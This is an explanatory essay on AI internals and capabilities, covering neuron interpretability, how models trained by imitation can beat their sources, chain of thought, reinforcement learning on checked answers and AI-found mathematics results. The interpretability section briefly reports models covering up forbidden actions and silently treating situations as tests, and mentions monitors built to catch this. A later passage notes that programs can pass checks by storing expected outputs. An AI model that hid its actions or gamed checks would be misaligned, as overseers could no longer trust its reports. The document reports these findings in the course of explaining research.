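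To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took pictures with matching captions. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that an image network represented most similarly. They then listed the captions that a language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. If each list has ten entries and two of them match, the score is 0.2; complete agreement would score 1. Better language models agreed more closely with image networks, but the highest scores were only about 0.16. The researchers acknowledged that they did not know whether this was high or low.

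Later tests have given mixed results. In 2025, Yuan and Søgaard found that their seven models' representations of the Othello board were highly similar, and Jha and colleagues translated representations of text from one model to another without any matched examples, which would be impossible if the two had nothing in common. In 2026, however, Gröger and colleagues found that larger networks get higher similarity scores on common measures partly because of their size. After they corrected for this, networks still matched in which items were close neighbours, but most of the evidence that their overall arrangements of items were converging disappeared.

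Networks can learn different solutions to the same simple task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work in which some networks learned modular addition by a rotation method called "Clock", while others learned a different method called "Pizza". In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on a wider range of similar tasks. The networks all used the same general kind of algorithm, but the specific components and the order in which they developed varied between networks. This variation makes it harder to predict one training run from another.

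### Superposition

Single neurons, the units in a network's layers, are the natural place to look for features in a large model, but many of them seem to respond to unrelated things. In the image network Inception v1, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe superposition as a possible cause. According to this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. With two neurons, for example, it could store three features as arrows 120 degrees apart:

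(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is present, the activity is (1, 0). To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activity by that feature's arrow, entry by entry, and adds up the results. This gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the other two. The layer then sets negative values to zero, which leaves the right answer. If the first two features are present together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and each of them reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Storing features this way works well as long as few of them occur together, which is true of most features in text.

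Bricken and colleagues tried to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the first one's activity from a larger set of features, using only a few at a time. They applied it to a 512-neuron layer and focused on one set of 4,096 features, most of which were easier to interpret than the neurons.

They also showed that a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition. Suppose four equally common situations each lead to a different next token, and a network has one neuron that can only be on or off. If the neuron turns on for one situation, the network predicts that situation's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82 nats. If it turns on for two of the four, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69 nats, so training favours the neuron that responds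 to two situations.

### The return to single neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata challenged the belief that neurons are hopelessly mixed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers, himself included, had misread the early evidence. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. He blames the confusing later layers of Inception v1 on faults in the network's design. Improving the design, without changing the network's size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

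Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Neurons that seem to detect a mixture of things often detect one idea that has broadened. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

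He calls this a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Other groups have more systematic evidence. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of only what activates them. One neuron adds "John" in two largely unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled at Anthropic, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

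In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activity they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

A 2.9% rise in loss is roughly what the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts for a model like Chinchilla trained with a sixth of the computation. The figure also comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models may therefore use too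 many parts at once for a person to follow, even if each part is readable.

### Why looking inside has not produced forecasts

Interpretability researchers have explained some sudden abilities after they appeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers usually derive a measure of progress from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages of training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues could track how their network's algorithm developed because they already knew which five frequencies it would end up using. Without that knowledge, someone examining the network after 5,000 passes would have had little reason to look for those five in particular.

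Developers could try to find a mechanism in a small model and watch for it while a larger one trains. Induction heads would suit this approach because they form in models of many sizes. But the approach wouldn't work for an ability that no small model has, because developers would have no mechanism to find beforehand.

Researchers also understand only part of any large model. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026), from the Alignment Research Center, describes networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Jacob Hilton asks for an explanation good enough to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. The largest network that the centre more or less fully understands has 32 weights, and it has tried and failed to explain one with 432. *Media Monitor* reports Hilton's estimate that researchers understand less than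 0.01% of the workings of the best models.

Hilton's standard is much stricter than Cammarata's, so both could be right. Someone could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together to produce the model's abilities. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

Two leading laboratories have turned away from trying to understand networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning,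 and some have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, so Anthropic needs to know what its existing models represent when they act.

A newer tool translates a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a list of internal numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped researchers find cases in which the model represented a situation as a test without saying so. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

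## How a model can outperform the people it learned from, 2024 to 2025

Researchers cannot yet tell from a network's weights whether it will outperform the people who produced its training data, but they can test this by controlling who produces the data. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that predicting human text does not limit a model to human ability, but he did not say under what conditions a model would exceed it. In 2024 and 2025, researchers mostly based at Harvard identified some of those conditions, using amateur chess games and facts about an invented world.

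### Why perfect imitation gives only the average

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave a name to the case in which a model trained to imitate several sources scores higher than the best of them. They call it transcendence, and define it as

R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is source number *i*, f̂ is the trained model, and *R* is the average score on some test, such as the share of questions answered correctly.

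Their first result was negative. Suppose three writers each produce a third of the training data, and they answer 30%, 40% and 50% of questions correctly. A network that minimizes its cross-entropy loss on unlimited data will give every answer the probability with which the writers give it. If the network then picks its answers at random according to those probabilities, which is what a temperature of 1 means, it will be right 40% of the time. For *k* sources,

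R(f̂) = (1/k) × Σ R(fᵢ)

This model can never outperform its best source, because an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. This result depends on every source being equally likely to have written about any given question.

### How a low temperature turns imitation into a vote

People who use a model can sample at temperatures other than 1. The temperature, τ, divides the scores in the network's last layer before they become probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1, so a low temperature makes likely answers even more likely.

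If many writers each answer a question correctly 40% of the time and spread their errors evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer makes up 10% of the data. If they all make the same mistake instead, that wrong answer makes up 60%.

| Temperature | Chance of a right answer if errors are spread out | Chance of a right answer if everyone makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
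| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature close to zero, the model always gives the most common answer, which is in effect a vote among its sources. The right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong answer, so it doesn't need a majority. Zhang and colleagues proved that some low temperature produces transcendence if and only if the model's top choice scores higher than the best source.

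A vote of this kind can help even with a single source. If a player usually finds the best move but sometimes plays a random one, the player's most common move is the best one, and a model that always picks it will play better than the player. A vote can also help when every source is wrong more often than right. If two writers each give the right answer 40% of the time, and one otherwise answers A while the other answers B, the right answer is still the most common in the combined data, at 40% against 30% each for A and B.

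### Learning chess from weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million weights on games from Lichess, a free chess site that rates its players. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The models received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. They were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

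Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the standard rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage scores about 95% of the points, so the model trained on players rated up to 1000 was far better than anyone it had learned from. As the theory predicted, the models surpassed their sources only at low temperatures.

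Most of the benefit of a low temperature came from a small share of positions. The researchers took 100 games that the model trained on the weakest players had played at a temperature of 0.001 and compared its moves with those it would have played at a temperature of 1. Stockfish estimated that the lower temperature raised the model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. In many positions it made little difference, but in some it added more than 5 points. A weak player may play sensibly for 20 moves and then lose the queen, but if different players blunder in different ways, no single blunder gets many votes.

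The model was still not a strong player. It played Stockfish's top move 30% of the time at the low temperature and 23% of the time at a temperature of 1.

The comparison with a vote is also less exact in chess than in the theory. After about 15 moves, nearly every position is new, so the training data contains no group of players who faced it. The network has to draw on the moves players made in other positions that it represents similarly.

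The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its training data lacked diversity. They found that in positions that came up often, players' moves varied less as the rating limit rose. On this view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but 1500-rated players tend to misunderstand the same things, so more than random mistakes separates them from 2000-rated players.

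This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Stronger players may agree more because they find the good moves, not because they share errors, and the measure cannot distinguish the two. It also leaves out most positions from the middle of the game. All the models had 50 million weights, so a limit on what a model of that size can learn from strings of moves might also explain why none went much beyond 1500.

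### Sources that write about what they know

Cancelling errors is one way a model can outperform all its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two others in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* and test all three in a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, linked by about 54,500 facts. The names are invented so that a pretrained network cannot already know the facts. Simulated sources write paragraphs of sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss."

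In the test of cancelling errors, each of 100 sources knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. GPT-2, trained on their paragraphs, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but close to 20% at a temperature of 1. For a typical fact, about 20 sources wrote the right name while the other 80 scattered their answers over many wrong ones, so the right name was usually the most common answer.

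The second route works without a low temperature, because it drops the assumption that all sources are equally likely to write about everything. Say that half the questions on a test are about law and half about cryptography. A lawyer gets 90% of the law questions right and 30% of the others, and a cryptographer does the reverse, so each scores 60% overall. If the lawyer wrote 80% of the text about law and the cryptographer wrote 80% of the text about cryptography, then a model sampling at a temperature of 1 will score

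0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

on both subjects, which is better than either of them. If each wrote half of the text on each subject, the model would score 60%, and if each wrote mostly about the other's subject, it would score only 42%.

For two sources, *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues proved that this kind of transcendence requires

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

*E* is the average over the test questions, rₐ(x) is how well *a* does on question *x*, and g(a|x) is the probability that text about *x* comes from *a*. In words, the source that does better on a question must also tend to be the one writing about it. In the example, the value is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for both subjects.

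The condition is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a better lawyer might get 90% on law and 80% on cryptography, while the cryptographer gets 30% and 85%. With the same division of writing, the condition holds, but the model scores 81% and the lawyer 85%, so the model would score higher if it imitated only the lawyer.

In the experiment, the researchers gave each source areas of expertise and varied how much it wrote about other topics. With enough sources, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each source's expertise covered only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy rose as sources wrote less outside their expertise.

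A model can also overcome a popular mistake when the people who know the right answer write more. If 90 amateurs share a misconception and write one passage each, while 10 specialists write 20 passages each, the right answer appears 200 times and the wrong one 90 times. On the internet, though, the people who write the most about a subject don't always know the most about it.

### Combining facts that no one source holds

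In the third route, the model has to answer questions that no single source answers. One source might state that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that the head of government there is Morrathis Voidstrider. Someone needs to have read both to name the head of government of the place where Glimmerhold died.

Abreu and colleagues divided the facts among sources by subject and trained a 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. To teach the format of two-step questions, they also included up to 80,000 two-step facts whose parts both came from one source. They then tested the model on questions whose two parts came from different sources.

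The model could recall the single facts almost perfectly, but it answered only 34% of these questions correctly. Always guessing the most common answer of the right kind would have scored 20%. Adding paragraphs that stated the single facts in more varied words raised accuracy to 37%. Accuracy rose to more than 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate name before its answer, which split a question that no source could answer into two questions, each of which some source could answer.

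The researchers offer an explanation for why training should teach a network to combine facts. A network could memorize every two-step fact separately, or it could store the single facts and learn a general way to chain them. Chaining takes less room once the number of two-step examples exceeds the number of single facts plus a fixed overhead for learning to chain. Here there were 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 single facts, so chaining should have been the simpler solution unless that overhead was large. An accuracy of 34% suggests that the network only partly learned to chain. Accuracy was still rising as the researchers added two-step examples, but they had run out of examples that a single source could supply.

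These figures come from a small model learning invented facts, so they are a poor guide to how well the best current models combine real ones. But the experiment shows that a model trained only to imitate can answer questions that none of its sources could.

### Language models against neuroscientists

Outside such controlled settings, nobody knows exactly what the people behind a model's training data knew, so researchers usually compare the model with experts who take the same test. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) did this with 200 summaries of studies published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each summary, they wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, such as a decrease instead of an increase in a brain region's activity. Models and experts had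 to pick the real one.

The 171 neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Counting only answers from people who rated their own expertise on that item in the top fifth raised this to 66.2%. The 15 language models averaged 81.4%, and each beat the human average. Luo and colleagues counted the version with the lower perplexity as a model's choice, so the models generated no text. Like a model at a temperature near zero, each took the option that was more probable given its training data.

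The researchers checked whether the models had memorized the summaries. They looked for text that was hard to compress in general but easy for the model to predict, which would suggest memorization, and found no sign of it in the test items. The models did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online before training ended. A small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, with the test items left out, also beat the experts.

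The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods as well. But the test is easier than a real forecast in one way, because the scientists wrote the background and methods after they knew their results and may have framed them to fit. The human experts saw the same text, though the models may have been better at picking up on any hints in it.

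Models and people also found different items difficult. Item difficulty correlated at only 0.15 between models and experts, compared with 0.75 between models. This is hard to explain if the models were just imitating a typical neuroscientist. Luo and colleagues suspect that predicting results in neuroscience depends on many weak, noisy signals across the literature, which would favour a system that has read far more papers than any person could. They also report that combining human and machine judgments works better than using either alone.

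### Later tests of scientific prediction

If a model works like a vote, it should beat individual experts, but beating a group's combined forecast is harder. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with the pooled forecasts of 119 experts on a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the actual results was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the experts, effectively a tie. For the older GPT-3.5, it was 0.07.

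Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, found a model that beat a group of specialists at predicting which of two AI research ideas would work better. On 45 pairs of ideas about language models, a majority vote of five specialists was right on 22 (48.9%), no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that could look up earlier papers was right on 29 (64.4%). The sample was small, and the difference was only seven pairs.

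Without further training, GPT-4.1 did no better than chance on the full test of 1,585 pairs. It reached 77% after Wen and colleagues trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons. Those outcomes came from experiments rather than people's opinions about which idea would work, so the model's success did not come from imitation alone.

Elsewhere the models' lead is small or absent. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Many questions required a number or an explanation instead of a choice between two options. The models were right 14–26% of the time and human experts about 20%. The experts were much better at judging which of their predictions to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered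 most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they expressed. In Luo and colleagues' test, the models' confidence did track their accuracy, but the researchers measured confidence from perplexity instead of asking the models.

The most recent test did not compare the models with people. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt. But the actual outcomes accounted for only about half of the variation in its predictions, and all five models underestimated how much difference the changes would make.

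### Mistakes that the sources share

A vote makes a shared mistake worse, as the example with a single popular wrong answer shows. *TruthfulQA* (2021) was an early test for this problem. It measures "imitative falsehoods", which are false statements that a model makes because people often write them. For example, a model that has read many times that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis may repeat it. The large models of the time were much less truthful than people on the test, and its developers thought that making models bigger was unlikely to help. Voting could explain why, since a model that imitates people better also reproduces their popular errors more faithfully.

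A further vote among several models helps only if their errors differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

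Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since exam writers try to include a tempting wrong answer. But such an answer wins votes whatever makes it tempting, so the practical problem is the same.

How often separately trained models make the same mistake depends on the subject. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, took 12 answers from one model to each of 30 problems from a mathematics competition. The most common answer was right for 11 problems, while the answer that a panel of four separately trained models most agreed on was right for 17. The four models almost never all made the same mistake in competition mathematics, but they did on 3% of a set of graduate science questions and on 14% of a broader test with ten options per question.

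A second limit in Liu's experiment was that the 12 candidates included the right answer for only 17 of the 30 problems, so no method of choosing among them could have solved more.

### What no source contains

The same limit applies to a model and its training data. A vote can pick out the right answer only if it is somewhere in what people have written. Zhang and colleagues write that their results are evidence that a model can remove errors, but not that it can find solutions beyond the reach of a human expert. Abreu and colleagues likewise say that their three routes do not cover "skill discovery", in which a model learns to do something none of its sources could.

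Choosing the most common answer can even hinder discovery. A model that imitated experts at a low temperature would almost never play a move like AlphaGo's move 37, because favoring common moves filters out rare brilliant moves along with rare blunders.

Combining facts is less restricted than voting. If one journal reports that a compound thins the blood, and another that thinner blood relieves some disease, a model can connect the two findings into a hypothesis that neither journal contained. A mathematical proof can also be a new arrangement of known steps. But the longer a chain of reasoning is, the more likely it is to contain an error. The training text can't show which new chains are sound, since nobody has written about them. Someone has to check the results, and a network trained on those checks can learn things its human sources never knew.

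## Learning from checked answers, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that large language models solve many more mathematics problems if they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. The researchers changed only the prompt, without further training. Suppose an example question asks how many unbroken eggs are left when five break out of three boxes of 12. An ordinary few-shot prompt would give only the answer, "31". A chain-of-thought prompt would also show that three boxes hold 36 eggs and that 36 − 5 = 31. With eight worked examples, PaLM solved about 57% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, compared with about 18% when the same examples gave only the answers.

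A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a long problem may need more calculation than it can do in the single step before the answer. Writing out the steps spreads the calculation over many tokens and keeps the intermediate results where later steps can use them. To see whether the extra tokens alone were enough, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before answering, but this did no better than ordinary prompting.

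Others soon got higher scores from the same models. Kojima and colleagues left out the worked examples and added "Let's think step by step", which raised a version of GPT-3 from 18% to 79% on a set of arithmetic word problems. Another Google group had PaLM write 40 chains of thought for each GSM8K problem and took the most common answer, which raised its score to 74%.

### Why a test gives a lower bound

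PaLM had the same weights when it scored 18% and when it scored 74%. Getting a trained model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation. Someone who tested PaLM only with ordinary prompts would have correctly measured how it performed with those prompts, but badly underestimated what it could do.

A test score is therefore usually a lower bound on what a model can do, since a better prompt, more attempts or a calculator might raise it. But a score can be too high if the questions were in the training data or the model can guess the answers. Testers cannot tell from a low score whether the model lacks the ability or they have not found the right way to ask. Chain of thought often lowered the scores of small models, which wrote fluent working that made no sense.

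The hints that van Adrichem and colleagues used for forecasting also show that models scoring near zero on an ordinary test can differ greatly in how close they are to solving the problems. On GSM8K, the Delphi models showed no measurable ability until training reached about 10²² calculations. When the researchers gave them solutions with half the words hidden, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ calculations scored above 7%. The hint supplies part of the solution, so these scores are not a lower bound on what the models can do alone.

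### Rewarding the attempts that succeed

If a model solves a problem only sometimes, developers can train it to do so more often. They need a question and a way to check the answer, but not a worked solution. OpenAI used this kind of training for o1, released in September 2024. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI disclosed little about its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a method of this kind, called group relative policy optimization, earlier that year.

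The model writes several attempts at the same question, at a temperature high enough for them to differ. A program gives each attempt a reward *r* of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then calculates how much better or worse each attempt did than the group:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose two attempts out of eight are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so the advantages are

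(1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 for each right attempt

(0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong attempt

Training then adjusts the weights much as pretraining does, but it uses text the model wrote itself and scales each adjustment by the advantage. In the kettle example, one step of pretraining raised the score for "stove" by 0.19. The scaled step would raise that score by 0.32 if the model had written "stove" in a right attempt, and lower it by 0.11 if the attempt was wrong. Real systems also limit how far a single update can change the probabilities.

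Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including mistakes in an attempt that ended well. This misplaced credit should mostly average out over many attempts, because good steps appear more often in the attempts that succeed.

If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Very hard questions are therefore nearly useless at first. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts has only a 0.8% chance of including a correct one.

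### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported applying this method directly to a base model, without first training it on human examples of reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded the model, R1-Zero, for correctly solving problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places, but did not grade the reasoning itself.

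R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The model's chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although it was not rewarded for length, and it increasingly went back over its work and tried other approaches. The reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek began training R1, the version it meant people to use, with several thousand readable examples.

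Later in 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's base model already went back and questioned its own work before any reinforcement learning. They also found that a detail of the method penalized long wrong answers less per token than short ones, which could have caused some of the growth in answer length. The rise in accuracy was real, but the test had only 30 problems, and they had been public for months before DeepSeek released the base model.

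### Why checking is easier than solving

Checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one. Most computer scientists believe this gap is unavoidable for some problems, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

Because checking an answer can be easier than finding it, a simple program can train a model far more capable than itself. A model that learns from checks needs only the problem, whereas a model that imitates people needs text in which someone has solved the problem or at least its parts. The model that learns from checks also gets the same reward for a correct answer whether its method is new or comes from a textbook. AlphaZero learned in the same way from the results of games.

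A check is useful only if it measures the right thing. Faulty reasoning can end in the right number, and a program can pass its tests by storing the expected outputs. Proofs are harder to check because most have no short final answer to compare. After trying an internal model on ten research problems, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

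Proof assistants avoid this problem. In Lean, the one most used for AI-written mathematics, someone states a theorem in a formal language, and a program checks that every step of the proof follows from earlier steps or from a few standard axioms. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means, so someone still has to read the statement, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

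### Whether training creates abilities or surfaces them

R1-Zero's base model already solved some AIME problems. Reinforcement learning may have taught it to solve new ones, or may only have made it more reliable on those it could already solve sometimes. Researchers distinguish these possibilities by counting how many problems a model solves at least once in many attempts.

Here is how that count can reverse a comparison, with one easy problem and one hard one:

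| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average for one attempt | Average for at least one success in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt. But it has concentrated its probability on a few approaches and lost the rare one that solved the hard problem.

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that models trained on checked answers did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but worse with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held for several families of models, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of university-level problems, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models also solved, at least once, nearly every problem that the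 trained models could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already reach. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

Rulin Shao and colleagues found more striking evidence for surfacing. They trained a Qwen model with random rewards, and its accuracy on a set of competition problems rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model already had, apparently a habit of reasoning in computer code. Random rewards did not work on other families of models, so results from Qwen alone are weak evidence about training with rewards in general.

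One reply to Yue and colleagues was that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of hitting the right one at least once. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand for this reason. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. By that measure, the trained models they tested stayed ahead however many attempts they allowed.

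Others thought the training had been too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including many logic puzzles. On some kinds of puzzle, the trained model solved problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tests where it was already good, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts hardly rose or even fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

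Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested one way a new skill might form. They taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that combined two of them. Afterwards the model could also combine more than two operations, which it had hardly ever managed before. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

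Some of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A base model gives every possible text some probability, so in a sense it can already write any proof. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will write the whole proof about once in 29 billion attempts. If training raises the figure to 90% per step, it will succeed 12% of the time. The model could already produce each step, but for practical purposes the ability to write the whole proof is new. It can learn to do this from shorter problems, without finding the 20-step proof during training. It solves a five-step problem about once in 400 attempts, which is often enough to learn from, and as it gets better at each step, it can solve longer problems.

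By 2026, the evidence suggested that short training on problems a model can already sometimes solve mostly makes it more reliable. It also suggested that longer training can add abilities if the model has the component skills and the problems are slightly too hard for it. Nearly all of these experiments used small open models, though, and the leading developers have trained much larger ones for longer and published little about it.

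### From ten results to hundreds

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that AI can go beyond what people knew, because an open problem has no answer to memorize. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an internal version of its next model, Astra. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's prices for another of its models. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a Lean proof for each argument.

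Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said the company had tried other major problems without success but had not spent much on each. Brown added that it had solved none of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

The next month it solved one. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents, running on a model not available to the public, showed that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", and that Lean confirmed the proof. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague, which OpenAI denies having seen.

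In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. Retraction Watch reported that they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz, the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Longer or repeated attempts might have raised that share.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the mathematics blog Xena Project. OpenAI withdrew three of the others the next day because of a sign error. Maier (2026) points out in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the withdrawals are a reason to trust the computer-checked results more than the rest, not to dismiss the collection.

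### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The textbook way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices uses eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method also works on large matrices if each quarter of the matrix is treated as a single number. Doubling the size then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so an *n*-by-*n* product takes about n^2.81 operations instead of n³.

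The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices can approach. It can't be below 2, because any method has to produce all n² entries of the answer. By 2024, decades of work had brought the best known method down to about n^2.371 steps. Many researchers expected ω to be 2, which would mean that multiplying large matrices takes hardly more work than writing down the answer.

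In early October, OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. According to Maier, mathematicians soon found their own proofs and extended the result. Shpilka (2026) worked out an explicit method in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. One group also showed that the argument behind the October result could not go below 9/4, which left open whether a completely different argument could.

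On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm can have a lower exponent, so ω is exactly 9/4. Doubling the size of very large matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 at best, rather than the 4 that an exponent of 2 would have given. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that multiplying n × n matrices takes at least a fixed multiple of n² operations, such as 2.5n², which did not rule out an exponent of 2.

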